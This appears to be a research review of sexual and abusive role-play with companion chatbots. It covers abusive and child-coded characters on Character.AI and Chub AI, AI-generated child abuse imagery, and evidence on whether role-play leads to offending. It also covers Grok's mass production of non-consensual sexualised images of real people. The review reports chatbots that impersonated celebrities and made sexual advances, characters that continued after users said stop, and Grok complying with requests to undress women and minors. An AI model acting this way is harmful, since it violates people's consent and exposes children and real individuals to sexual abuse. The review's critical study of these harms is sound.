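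Better evidence will be hard to get because researchers cannot ethically assign children to sexual conversations and compare them with a control group. They could follow children over several years, recording what kind of chatbot each one used, who began the sexual talk and how long it went on. They would also have to separate any effect of the chatbot from the effects of pornography, which most teenagers have already seen, and of the loneliness or distress that may have led a child to the chatbot. In Australia, 17 percent of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion chatbot, compared with 7 percent of children without a disability or diagnosis. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore show more troubled children among the users even if the chatbots had done no harm.

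## What abusive characters and scenarios do users build?

Users build many romances in which the character has power over the user, fewer violent or abusive characters and, on at least one platform, thousands of sexualised characters presented as children. The best figures are for Character.AI, where two research teams have copied millions of public characters. On other platforms, most of the evidence comes from keyword searches and investigators' visits, which can show that abusive characters exist but not what share of all characters they make up.

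### Romance, power and violence on Character.AI

Lee and Joseph started with the users featured on Character.AI's home page, followed the site's links between users, and collected just over 3 million characters, with at most five from each creator. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million between April and August 2025. They started with a list of characters published by the company, then copied the other public characters by the same creators. Their collection averages about 17 characters per creator, so prolific creators count for more.

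The researchers read only a small part of the larger collection, made up of 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters and 1,000 chosen at random. They sorted these characters by the relationship and setting in each description. The typical popular character had exchanged almost 29 million messages with users, and the typical randomly chosen one about 800.

| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
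|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Possessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |
| Danger, captivity or forced closeness | 10% | 10% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

One character can appear in several rows. A jealous gangster husband who threatens the user would count in at least four.

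These categories are wider than their names suggest. "Intimate" covers spouses and secret crushes as well as explicitly physical relationships, so not all of the 63 percent were built for sex. Unequal power usually means that the character is the user's boss, a celebrity or a prince. Violence includes shouting and humiliation, harm to people other than the user, and general descriptions such as "ruthless". Kieserman and colleagues describe the language as "not overly graphic". Still, some descriptions make abuse part of the relationship, and a few present the character's cruelty as an obstacle the user must overcome to win his love.

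The researchers did not separately count characters that involve sexual violence. They labeled a description "taboo" if it combined intimacy with a family relationship or paired a minor with an adult, but they did not publish the share of descriptions with that label.

Violence, unequal power and controlling attachment are more common among the popular characters. Users may prefer such stories, or the site may have promoted them. Popular characters may also have fuller descriptions, which would give the researchers more to find. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but it suggests that a random sample of characters understates how much of the site's use involves violent or controlling characters.

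Lee and Joseph measured power differently and found more inequality. They asked two graduate students, who did not know the purpose of the task, to read 300 greetings each and judge whether the user was more or less powerful than the other characters in the scene. The user was less powerful in 42.8 percent of their answers and more powerful in 16.8 percent. The rest were equal or unclear. This is far above the 16 percent that Kieserman and colleagues found in their random sample, probably because the students judged any difference in standing, while Kieserman and colleagues looked for a defined imbalance of money, status or physical strength. A shy pupil talking to a popular one, for example, might count as unequal only in Lee and Joseph's study.

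Lee and Joseph used software to group similar greetings and identify common plots. One of the largest groups was relationship drama with boyfriends and husbands, who ranged from supportive to abusive. Several other groups involved arranged marriages to mafia bosses and princes. The most popular romantic plot was a school crush, usually innocent and with both people shy. The analysis left out greetings longer than 500 letters, so it may have missed some of the more elaborate scenarios. The researchers also don't give an overall share for scenarios involving sex or violence.

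### How many of the characters are minors?

Kieserman and colleagues write that "an overwhelming majority" of Character.AI's characters were explicitly coded as underage, but this doesn't match their own figures. Only 23 percent of the popular characters in their samples and 16 percent of the random ones had a stated age. Among characters with a stated age, 21 percent of the popular ones and 28 percent of the random ones were 13 to 17, and 4 percent in each group were younger. Characters stated to be 13 to 17 therefore made up about 5 percent of the whole popular sample and 4 percent of the random one, and those stated to be under 13 made up less than 1 percent of each.

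The true proportion of minors is probably higher, since many characters in school settings had no stated age. But a teenage character is not necessarily sexualised. Character.AI allowed users as young as 13 when the team collected its data, and teenagers may well want to talk to characters their own age. The researchers are concerned that nothing stopped an adult from writing a child character and giving it flirtatious or sexual traits. They found one character described as a paedophile and reported it to the company, but it was still on the site several months later.

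### Sexualised characters presented as children

Chub AI has been much more open about such material. McGlynn and colleagues found that users creating a character there see a drop-down menu of suggested categories, including incest, rape, underage, family, schoolgirl and two slang terms for young girls and boys. Their summary places this menu on Character.AI, but their screenshot of it, dated 5 February 2026, supports placing it on Chub AI. The summary also lists violent rape and domestic abuse as standard categories on Chub AI. The site received 11.3 million visits in January 2026.

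Character.AI's public rules prohibit child exploitation and pornography, but McGlynn and colleagues found no explicit ban on rape or incest in a plot.

Graphika, a company that studies online networks, published the largest count of sexualised child characters in its March 2025 report *Character Flaws*. Its analysts used keywords to search five platforms for characters active on 31 January 2025, and found more than 10,000 that were labelled as sexualised minors or offered role-play with them.

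Nearly all of these characters were on Chub AI. The analysts counted 7,140 characters there labelled as sexualised girls, and about 4,000 labelled as underage and able to take part in explicit or implied child abuse scenarios. They do not say how far the two groups overlap. They found a little over 100 in total on the other four platforms, Character.AI, SpicyChat, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. The scenarios included abuse within the family, grooming and commercial sexual exploitation.

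A keyword search finds only what creators have labelled, so part of the gap between Chub AI and the other sites may come from how openly creators label their characters on each one. Graphika reports that some creators disguise a character's age, which would make the count too low. But creators can also apply labels loosely, and the analysts did not talk to any of these characters to see how they behaved. The report also doesn't give the total number of characters on Chub AI, so readers can't calculate what percentage the 10,000 represent.

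Graphika also searched for hateful and violent extremist characters, and found no more than 50 on any platform. The analysts think individuals made most of those, whereas sexualised characters had the support of communities on Reddit, 4chan and Discord, where people shared technical advice, commissioned characters, held competitions and asked each other for ideas. Some character pages advertised that the characters worked with commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The problem is therefore not confined to models that people run on their own computers, although the companies did not necessarily allow this use.

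Some chatbot services have also contained child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds and removes such material, received its first reports of these images on chatbot services in June 2025. By September, its analysts had recorded 17 incidents on a single site, according to IWF's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025). The site was on the open web and at first seemed to offer harmless characters. *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (Hardy, 2025) describes several characters there that simulated sexual scenarios with child avatars, some of whom appeared to be as young as seven. McGlynn and colleagues add that the site gave users some free chat time and then charged for unlimited access.

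IWF (2026) reports that some services now advertise both sexual conversation with a simulated child and image generation, and that some also give users guidance on grooming. The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from all sources as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. The 17 chatbot incidents appear to be a small part of that, although incidents and images can't be compared directly. The IWF can classify only photographs and images that look like photographs, so a site that offered abusive role-play only in text would not add to its totals.

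There is much less evidence about scenarios in which an adult character is raped or otherwise abused. McGlynn and colleagues say that investigators have understandably concentrated on children. They think non-consensual scenarios with adults are probably common, because mainstream pornography sites carry similar material, but they call for research on the question. Their direct evidence consists of individual cases, such as a test by the writer Laura Bates in which a chatbot on the EVA AI app refused in character but continued with a rape scenario. The test shows that one app allowed the scenario, but not how many users ask for it.

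### Characters published and chats held

Counting characters is a poor way to judge how much people use them, because most characters get very little use. In Lee and Joseph's collection, 1.6 percent of the characters, or about 48,000, accounted for more than 80 percent of all interactions. A single popular abusive character could matter more than thousands that hardly anyone opens.

At least some of the characters in Graphika's report attracted users. Its examples from Chub AI had between about 20,000 and 109,000 chats each, and a fantasy scenario on JanitorAI that it placed in the same group had 4.5 million. Graphika chose these as illustrations, so the figures are not averages. They are also counts of chats rather than people, and one person may have returned many times.

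A character's description also doesn't determine what happens in the conversation. Kieserman and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether a violent description always produces a violent chatbot. A model may refuse to play the part, or the user may steer a mafia boss into a quiet domestic story. A user can also take a character with an innocent description and introduce abuse in the chat. Studies of descriptions would count the mafia boss but miss the abuse added to the innocent character.

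### Dark fiction or abuse of a real person?

The Character.AI figures include both conventional romance and material that many people would find disturbing. Both research teams point out that powerful men, jealous lovers and kidnappers are stock characters in romance novels and fan fiction. Reading or writing a story in which a woman falls in love with her captor is not evidence that someone wants to be captured or to capture anyone. Lee and Joseph judge that most of the site consists of "relatively benign fanfiction", but they do not rule out harm. They suggest studying how more powerful male characters affect women who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

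People who build sexual characters disagree about sexualised child characters. Graphika found that some members of the Reddit communities thought such characters went too far, while contributors to 4chan's technology board showed little concern. Most of Graphika's examples are invented children, some come from well-known books and films, and a few represent real people, who can be harmed by the character's existence.

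An AI-generated picture in a chat may show a real child, even if the character's name and story are made up. The IWF has found offenders making and sharing image models that reproduce known victims of abuse, including one person who shared models of 128 victims. A count that combines text about invented characters with images of real victims therefore gives little idea of how many people have been wronged. It also doesn't show whether the role-play leads anyone to offend.

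### Public platforms and private use

Both Character.AI collections leave out private characters, and neither covers chatbots that people run themselves. Someone who wants a character for an abusive scenario has good reason to keep it private, so figures based on public characters may be too low. But people who publish characters often want attention, and one creator in Graphika's sample told others that he enjoyed the approval his characters received. Extreme characters might therefore be more common among published characters than among those people make for themselves.

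Leaks can show some of what people write when they expect nobody to see it. Examples are the 2024 breach of Muah.ai, a companion service, and the exposed role-play servers that the security company UpGuard studied in 2025.

But leaked data may not be representative of companion chatbot use overall. Muah.ai's customers may have wanted different things from people on Character.AI, and UpGuard could see only unsecured servers. One person can write hundreds of requests, so the percentage of messages about a topic can't be read as the percentage of users who asked for it. The requests also don't show whether the model produced what users asked for.

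*Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used three language models to sort 5,504 Reddit posts from eight companion communities, including those for Replika, Nomi and Character.AI. Of the 970 posts that were mainly about the writer's relationship with their own chatbot, 73 (7.5 percent) were mainly about sex or erotic role-play. Companionship and romance accounted for about 46 percent each.

Fabes concludes that public talk about AI companions is not mostly about sex, but warns that this is weak evidence about private use. Some communities ban explicit posts, and people may not want to discuss their sexual habits with strangers. Each post was also assigned only one main topic, so a post about companionship that mentioned erotic role-play counted as companionship.

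The way Fabes gathered the posts may have lowered the figure further. The search terms concerned attachment, emotion and personal growth, and none was sexual. Storytelling and role-play formed a separate category outside the 970 posts, and some sexual stories may be in it. Fabes also excluded the official JanitorAI community because it was a company forum, although it had more posts (1,166) than any community that remained in the study.

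The low figure is evidence that people who write publicly about their relationships with companions do not use them mainly for sex. The study did not look for abusive role-play, so the figure does not measure how common it is, and users who engage in it have more reason than most to keep it off a public forum.

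## Does role-playing abuse lead to real abuse?

Nobody knows whether acting out abuse with a chatbot makes a person more likely to abuse someone. No published experiment, panel study or clinical report has measured offending among people who do it. People debating the question rely on studies of pornography, childlike sex dolls and child abuse material, which have conflicting results and mostly can't separate cause from effect.

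### What each hypothesis predicts

The rehearsal hypothesis is that role-playing abuse makes a user more likely to commit it. *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (Harper and Lievesley, 2022) describes one possible route, in which sexual pleasure rewards the fantasy and strengthens the desire until the user needs a real victim to feel the same satisfaction. McGlynn and colleagues fear another route, normalisation, in which abuse comes to seem acceptable.

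The outlet hypothesis is that role-play prevents abuse by satisfying a desire that some users would otherwise act on. A weaker version is that role-play has no effect on whether people commit abuse, because that depends on desires and self-restraint they had before they used the app.

| | Rehearsal | Outlet | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes after a person starts | More accepting of abuse | No more accepting | Unchanged |
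| Offending after a person starts | Rises | Falls | Unchanged |
| Offending if the role-play stops | Stops rising, may fall | Rises | Unchanged |
| Users compared with non-users | Users probably offend more | Could go either way | Users may still offend more |

The main difficulty in answering this question is the selection effect. People who already want to abuse someone have more reason to seek out abusive role-play, so they may be over-represented among its users even if it has no effect on them. This effect can also hide a benefit. If role-play makes high-risk users somewhat less dangerous, they could still offend more often than people who never had the desire to abuse.

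The role the user plays also matters, and Lee and Joseph found that Character.AI users more often play the weaker character. Playing a captive might affect what someone will tolerate from a partner, but the idea that role-play rehearses real abuse strictly applies only to users who play the abuser.

### The little direct evidence

In January 2025, Pearson and Curtis wrote in *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* that no reliable source described how or why people sext with AI, or whether it harmed or helped them. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) includes accounts from users who felt hooked on sexual chats. Some used chatbots to explore material they feared would be unacceptable offline, and kept coming back because they could get exactly what they wanted. This could support either the rehearsal hypothesis, which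 depends on repeated reward, or the outlet hypothesis, which depends on users confining such material to a chatbot. The accounts don't show whether anyone's behaviour towards other people changed.

The closest thing to a measurement is a conference poster, *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same* (Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin, 2025). It analysed anonymous answers from about 3,000 members of a dark-web forum for people attracted to children. It compared those who had viewed only fictional sexual material about children, such as animation or AI-generated images, with those who had also viewed material showing real children. One question covered sexual conversation with a fictional child, with role-play, avatars and AI as examples.

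| What members reported | Viewed fictional material only (1,196) | Viewed both kinds (1,807) |
|---|---|---|
| Flirting or sexual conversation with a fictional child | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Flirting or sexual conversation with a real child | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Offline sexual contact with a real child | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Arrest, charge or conviction for a sexual offence | 0.8% | 3.4% |

Members who had viewed real abuse were about 16 times as likely to report abusing a child as those who had not. Both groups role-played equally often, so role-play does not explain the difference. Samithamby and colleagues suggest that people who stick to fiction may be at lower risk, and that those who view both need help first.

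This is weaker evidence against rehearsal than it looks. Only 141 of the 1,807 members who had viewed both kinds reported contact with a child, so even if nearly all of those 141 had role-played, the group's average would barely change. The poster doesn't compare members who role-played with members who did not, which would be more useful. The survey also has no dates, so a member may have abused a child years before trying role-play. And people who admit to viewing illegal images may be more willing to admit to other crimes.

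### Fifty years of research on pornography

Pornography has been studied for much longer, and two teams that pooled the research reached opposite conclusions. *A meta-analysis of pornography consumption and actual acts of sexual aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries. People who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression, with an average correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Pornography use accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in aggression between people. The link was stronger for verbal aggression than for physical aggression. According to *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression*, the link was weaker in longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time and so give a better idea of which came first.

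*Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (Ferguson and Hartley, 2020) pooled experiments, surveys and population studies going back to the 1970s. It found no link between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression, and a weak one for violent pornography. Better-designed studies tended to show a weaker relationship, while those that cited the literature one-sidedly tended to show a stronger one, which suggests that some researchers' expectations influenced their results.

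Sexual aggression tended to fall where pornography became more available, as the outlet hypothesis predicts. But policing, attitudes to women and many other things changed over the same decades, and a falling national rate can't show what happened to the people who watched the most.

The teams disagree less about violent pornography, which is the closer comparison for role-played abuse. Wright and colleagues thought violent content might make matters worse, and Ferguson and Hartley could not tell whether it influenced viewers or merely attracted aggressive people. Stetson University's press release about Ferguson and Hartley's analysis, *Stetson Researcher Says Porn Does Not Cause Violent Sex Crimes* (2020), has a headline that goes further than their conclusion about violent content.

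Newer surveys show the same pattern. In *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men*, a survey of almost 2,000 heterosexual men, those who watched violent pornography more often were slightly more likely to report committing sexual violence in the past year. Watching pornography in general was not significantly linked to sexual violence. In *Moderating Effects on the Link between Violent Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, de Roos and Ferrando (2025) found a similar link among only about 200 male Dutch students. The link was stronger in men who thought pornography was realistic and believed their friends accepted myths about rape. Both surveys questioned people only once, so selection could explain either result.

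Panel studies deal with this better because they test whether pornography use at one point predicts aggression later. In *Testing the Confluence Model*, Kohut, Landripet and Štulhofer (2020) followed 936 teenage boys in Zagreb and 743 in Rijeka, surveying them roughly every five months. They were testing the theory that pornography makes sexual aggression more likely only in men who are already hostile to women and detached about sex. Hostility to women was associated with sexual aggression in both cities, but pornography use did not raise the odds of later aggression, even among the boys the theory classed as high-risk.

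That is the strongest single result against rehearsal, but it has limits. The boys answered one question about pornography in general, not about violent material. In any one round, 3 to 8 percent of those who answered reported an aggressive act, so an effect confined to a few high-risk boys would be easy to miss. By contrast, *Prospective Associations Between Pornography Viewing and Sexual Aggression Among Adolescents*, which surveyed American pupils five times over three years, reports that pornography use and sexual aggression each predicted the other, which would mean selection and influence both operate.

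Experiments could establish the direction of causation, but researchers can't ethically try to cause a sexual assault, so they measure attitudes instead. Kohut and colleagues describe an experiment in which pornography increased support for violence against women only among men low in agreeableness. If chatbots have a similar effect, most users would be unaffected, and averaging results across all users would obscure a dangerous minority.

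### Dolls and child abuse material

The owner of a childlike sex doll takes an active part, as a chatbot user does, instead of only watching, as with a video. Harper and Lievesley surveyed 85 men who owned such dolls and 120 men who were attracted to children but owned none. They measured interest in abuse with a questionnaire about hypothetical scenarios, which only 79 of the men completed. On a scale from 1 to 7, owners averaged 2.14 and non-owners 3.00, a moderate difference (0.61 standard deviations).

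The outlet hypothesis predicts a gap in that direction, but so does selection, since men with less interest in real children may be the ones who settle for a doll. The men's reports of what they had done support neither hypothesis. Fifteen of 74 owners (20 percent) and 16 of 102 non-owners (16 percent) reported sexual activity with a child since turning 18. The difference is not statistically significant, but samples this small could miss a substantial effect in either direction. Some owners may also have offended before they got a doll.

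When Harper and Lievesley analysed all their measures together, owners still reported less arousal at the abuse scenarios, but they now reported expecting to enjoy them more. The statistical model had 20 predictors and a small sample, and some of its estimates are so extreme that neither result deserves much weight. *Do child-like sex dolls increase or decrease the risk of harm?*, a summary from the researchers' own university, Nottingham Trent, concludes that the study supports neither view.

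Harper and Lievesley criticise a 2019 Australian Institute of Criminology report for calling it "reasonable to assume" that the dolls could increase abuse, even though it found no empirical evidence on their effects. The report also noted, correctly, that there was no evidence of therapeutic benefit. Each side in this debate tends to cite the lack of evidence only against the other side's claims.

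Lievesley and Harper (2026), in *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials*, report a larger survey of 733 people attracted to children. Those who used fictional sexual material about children were more willing to offend, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Willingness to offend was higher in people who thought sex between adults and children was acceptable, and lower in people who were sexually satisfied.

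The adjustment may have removed the effect in dispute, so this result supports the no-effect view less than it appears to. If fictional material harms people by making them more accepting of abuse, comparing only people with equally accepting attitudes will hide that harm. Adjusting for satisfaction will likewise hide the benefit if the material prevents abuse by leaving people satisfied. Researchers would need repeated measurements to tell whether the attitudes came before the material or after it.

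Surveys of people who look for real abuse images produce much more alarming numbers. Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues surveyed 1,546 people who were searching for such images on the dark web. Forty-two percent said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing the material, and 58 percent said they had feared that viewing it might lead them to commit sexual acts. But the survey, titled "Help us to help you", may have attracted people who were worried about themselves, and it doesn't establish that viewing the material caused them to seek contact. The respondents had also sought images of real victims, which most users of fictional role-play may never do.

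Campaigners often state the causal claim as settled. CARE's *Online AI-generated child sexual abuse material increased in 2025* (2026) quotes the IWF's view that such material "increases the risk of contact offending". Global Initiative's *Abuse at scale* argues that synthetic images will not replace real exploitation and could attract new offenders. It cites police operations as evidence, but these prove that the trade exists, not that synthetic images created new abusers. *Differentiating Men With Sexual Interest in Children* (Woodlock, Whitten and colleagues, 2026) reports that men who had engaged in sexual behaviour with minors were more likely to watch violent pornography or pornography involving animals, but these men may have had unusual tastes before they watched any of it.

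### Would a chatbot be worse?

Findings about videos may not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot responds to the user. If those responses make the abuse feel more real, the Dutch students' results suggest this could matter. McGlynn and colleagues also argue that Character.AI's characters appear to treat a refusal or a sign of distress as part of the story instead of a reason to stop. A user who plays the abuser might learn from this that refusals can be ignored.

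People also learn from partners who disagree with them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* argues that close friends and lovers sometimes surprise us in ways that change us, whereas an agreeable chatbot is more likely to reinforce the attitudes a user already has. It also cites a survey in which people more hostile to women were more interested in a sexual relationship with a robot. If the same is true of chatbots, the users with the most troubling attitudes would get the most reinforcement. A simple comparison of users and non-users would also make chatbots look harmful, even if they hadn't changed anyone's attitudes.

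But the features that would make a chatbot a better rehearsal would also make it a better substitute for abuse. If a tailored, responsive character satisfies a user more than a video does, the user might have less desire left to act on. A text story also lacks much of what an actual assault involves, including a victim who can be hurt and the risk of arrest. Knowing a chatbot's features is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

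### Is it wrong even if nobody acts on it?

Some objections to role-playing abuse would hold even if it never led to an offence. The clearest applies when a picture in the chat shows a real child. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* says that reusing images of real victims victimises them again, and Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) reports that many image models need only one reference picture. This objection does not apply to a text story about a fictional person.

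Mulert (2026), in *Contextual negation by moral opposition*, offers an objection that doesn't depend on role-play leading to real abuse. She considers sex robots built to simulate rape, and imagines someone using one alone on a desert island until he dies. Many people would still find this wrong, although it could not affect anyone else. Building on work by the philosopher John Tillson, she argues that it is wrong because taking sexual pleasure in simulated rape expresses disrespect for real rape victims.

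The same objection seems to apply to couples who role-play rape, but Mulert thinks some of them can answer it. They agree on limits beforehand, use a safe word that immediately ends the scene, and look after each other afterwards. In doing so, they affirm consent even though the story they act out violates it. A person alone with a machine has nobody to negotiate with, so Mulert concludes that using such a robot is always wrong, and she extends this reasoning to simulations with machines in general.

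The argument is persuasive for a user who enjoys playing a rapist with a character designed to resist. It is less persuasive for the many chatbot users who play the weaker part, since they don't impose their will on anyone, even in the story. Anyone who makes the argument also has to explain why it is acceptable for a novelist to spend months alone imagining a rape. The person's purpose seems to matter, as well as whether they are alone. A novelist may want readers to understand the victim, and so might some people who write with a chatbot.

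A more practical objection concerns police work. Euronews reports that investigators find it increasingly difficult to tell synthetic images from real photographs, so they may search for a child who does not exist or dismiss a photograph of a real child as fake. By contrast, Malcolm (2025), of the Center for Online Safety and Liberty, argues that pursuing fictional material has diverted resources from prosecuting real abuse. Both claims could be true, and together they favour concentrating on realistic images but give police little reason to read private text.

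Defenders of role-play appeal to freedom of thought and fiction. In 2025, Australia, Canada and Britain banned a video game that simulated rape. Its makers argued that people should do as they like in sex "as long as they don't harm anyone". A story that nobody else reads is close to a fantasy, and few people think the state should punish fantasies. Role-play with a chatbot differs from a fantasy in that a company's software writes half of it, and the company may keep the text and train on it.

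Publishing a scenario for strangers is easier to restrict than role-playing it in private. McGlynn and colleagues cite *Perrin v UK*, in which the European Court of Human Rights rejected a free-expression challenge from a man convicted of publishing obscene material, partly because anyone could see the material on a free preview page. The judgment is a much weaker guide to conversations that only the user can see.

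Some survivors of sexual violence, and some clinicians, see value in controlled role-play. A survivor may want to revisit a frightening situation with the power to stop it or change the ending. A chatbot offers privacy and won't react with shock, which could help someone who isn't ready to involve another person. But the benefit depends on the survivor having control, and users of several companion apps have described characters that carried on after being told to stop. Nobody has yet tested this use in a clinical trial, and the evidence that it helps survivors is no stronger than the evidence that it harms them. Still, a blanket ban on role-playing abuse would block survivors from using it this way, along with people who fantasize about committing abuse.

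### What would settle the causal question?

The most informative study would restrict role-play for randomly chosen users rather than encourage it. A company would recruit consenting adults who already role-play abuse of fictional adults. For a randomly chosen half, the chatbot would decline such scenes and offer another story, while the rest would continue as before. Everyone in the study would have already sought out the material, so differences between people who seek it out and people who don't could not explain a later difference between the groups. Researchers would measure attitudes and conduct before the change and for several years afterwards, and would record which role each user played. They would publish their analysis plan in advance, including how they would identify high-risk users.

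The study would have to be very large. Suppose 1 percent of users would commit an offence during the study, and role-play raised that to 1.2 percent. Researchers would need about 43,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A smaller study could detect changes in attitudes, but pornography research that used attitudes as a proxy for conduct has left much in dispute.

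Measuring the offences is just as hard. Official records miss many of them. In the dark-web survey, 7.8 percent of the members who had viewed real abuse reported sexual contact with a child, but only 3.4 percent had ever been arrested, charged or convicted for any sexual offence. Confidential questionnaires would find more offences, but participants who had offended would be confessing to crimes that researchers in some places would have to report. Those participants would therefore have the strongest reason to lie or drop out.

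Users in the restricted group could also move to another app or run a model at home, which would make the two groups more alike and hide any effect. The design could not include role-play about children, because an ethics committee is unlikely to let a company keep supplying it. To study that kind of role-play, researchers would have to follow volunteers over time, ideally starting before they first tried a chatbot, and check whether changes in each person's use came before changes in their attitudes.

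OpenAI has said it wants long-term research before it allows erotica. Only companies can run a randomised version of that research, since they control what the chatbot writes, but a company that found its product increased sexual violence would have produced evidence against itself. Outside researchers would need a guarantee, before the study began, that they could publish whatever they found.

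## How are chatbots used to sexualise real people without consent?

Some people build a sexual character with a real person's name and traits. Others have a chatbot make or alter sexual images of someone, or ask it to help harass or blackmail them. Researchers have measured only the images at scale, mainly because users of the social network X publicly used Grok to make huge numbers of them in the winter of 2025–26.

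### Characters modelled on real people

The best-known cases involve celebrities. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of chatbots imitating celebrities (*Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*). Users made many of them, but a Meta employee made at least three, including two of Swift. In several weeks of tests, the chatbots often claimed to be the real stars and routinely made sexual advances. Some produced realistic pictures of the women they imitated in lingerie. Meta said its tools should not have made those pictures, blamed poor enforcement of its own rules, and deleted about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before the story appeared.

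The best-known impersonation complaint about Character.AI did not involve sex. In October 2024 an American father, Drew Crecente, discovered a character with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter, who was murdered in 2006. He found it only because he had set up a Google alert for her name. The company removed the character after the family complained.

A chatbot that impersonates a private person can put her in physical danger by giving strangers her address. In early 2025 a Massachusetts man agreed to plead guilty to stalking a university professor. According to court filings, he used CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI to build chatbots that posed as her, talked sexually with other users and invited them to her home.

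A celebrity's fans or lawyers may notice a publicly listed character modelled on the celebrity. People who aren't famous are unlikely to search for themselves on a role-play site, and they can't find a character that its maker keeps private. Nobody has published a count of characters modelled on people who aren't famous, and one would be hard to make because an unknown person's name looks just like an invented one.

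### Help with harassment

Someone who wants to harass or extort another person can ask a chatbot to draft messages or plan an approach. The target usually learns of the threats but may never learn that a chatbot helped, and may not notice covert tracking at all. Cases are therefore very hard to count, and most of what is known comes from individual prosecutions.

In December 2025, US prosecutors charged a Pittsburgh-area man with stalking more than ten women. According to the indictment, he said ChatGPT had encouraged him to continue the podcast where he talked about them. This is his own account of the chatbot's replies, and it does not show whether he would have stopped without them.

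### What people did with Grok

Grok could alter photographs months before the scandal. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that from about April 2025, users could tell Grok's account on X to edit an image. In July, a new model preserved the face of the person pictured better. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted.

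Users could now ask a chatbot to edit a stranger's photograph to show the person in less clothing or a sexual pose. If they asked Grok's account in a public thread, it posted the result there, sometimes directly under a picture a woman had shared of herself. Some edits seem intended to humiliate. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes one that put a bikini on the body of a woman killed by a US immigration agent.

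Use of Grok to make images rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

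Several groups have tried to measure how many of the images were sexual. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives an early count based on more than 20,000 images. The Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou collected Grok's public conversations at random moments in February and March. Their AI model flagged 2,643 likely cases, and a person checked every one.

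| Count | Dates | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images with people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations with an image in which a user asked to sexualise a real person and Grok complied | 3% |

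The Times figure gives 1.8 million images when scaled up to all of Grok's output, and the CCDH figure gives about 3 million. Neither figure is a count of non-consensual images. CCDH included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear and did not say how many of the people pictured had not consented, as SpaceDaily points out. It also could not tell whether the original photographs were already sexual, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported.

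CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample, or about 0.5 percent, and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics' figure of 2 percent covers everyone who looked 18 or younger, whether or not the image was sexual, and relies on an AI model to estimate age, so it isn't comparable with CCDH's. Both counts also leave out private use. According to Indicator, the IWF found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

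### What the new limits changed

xAI began investigating on 28 December, by its own account to the Canadian commissioner. On 8 January X restricted image-making through Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the account to put real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to block the generation of such images wherever they were illegal, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could go on making sexual images in private.

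CCDH counted any sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people, so the fall from 65 percent to 3 percent in the table does not measure the effect of these limits. AI Forensics provides a better comparison because it used the same measure twice. The Canadian commissioner notes that people in minimal attire appeared in over half of the first sample and in close to 10 percent of images by 13 and 14 January. Charging for the feature probably contributed to this drop, though bad publicity and fading interest may have too.

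The abuse continued after both restrictions. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases among 50,041 conversations from that period. In 57 of these cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Another 1,436 conversations had images that were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed them. If all of those were abusive, the rate would be nearly 6 percent.

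About 81 percent of the targets appeared to be women or girls. The researchers' model classed 23 percent as private individuals, but that figure is very rough because the model assigned people's public roles correctly only about half the time. Most of the 839 users involved appeared only once, but nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases, so suspending persistent offenders could prevent many of them.

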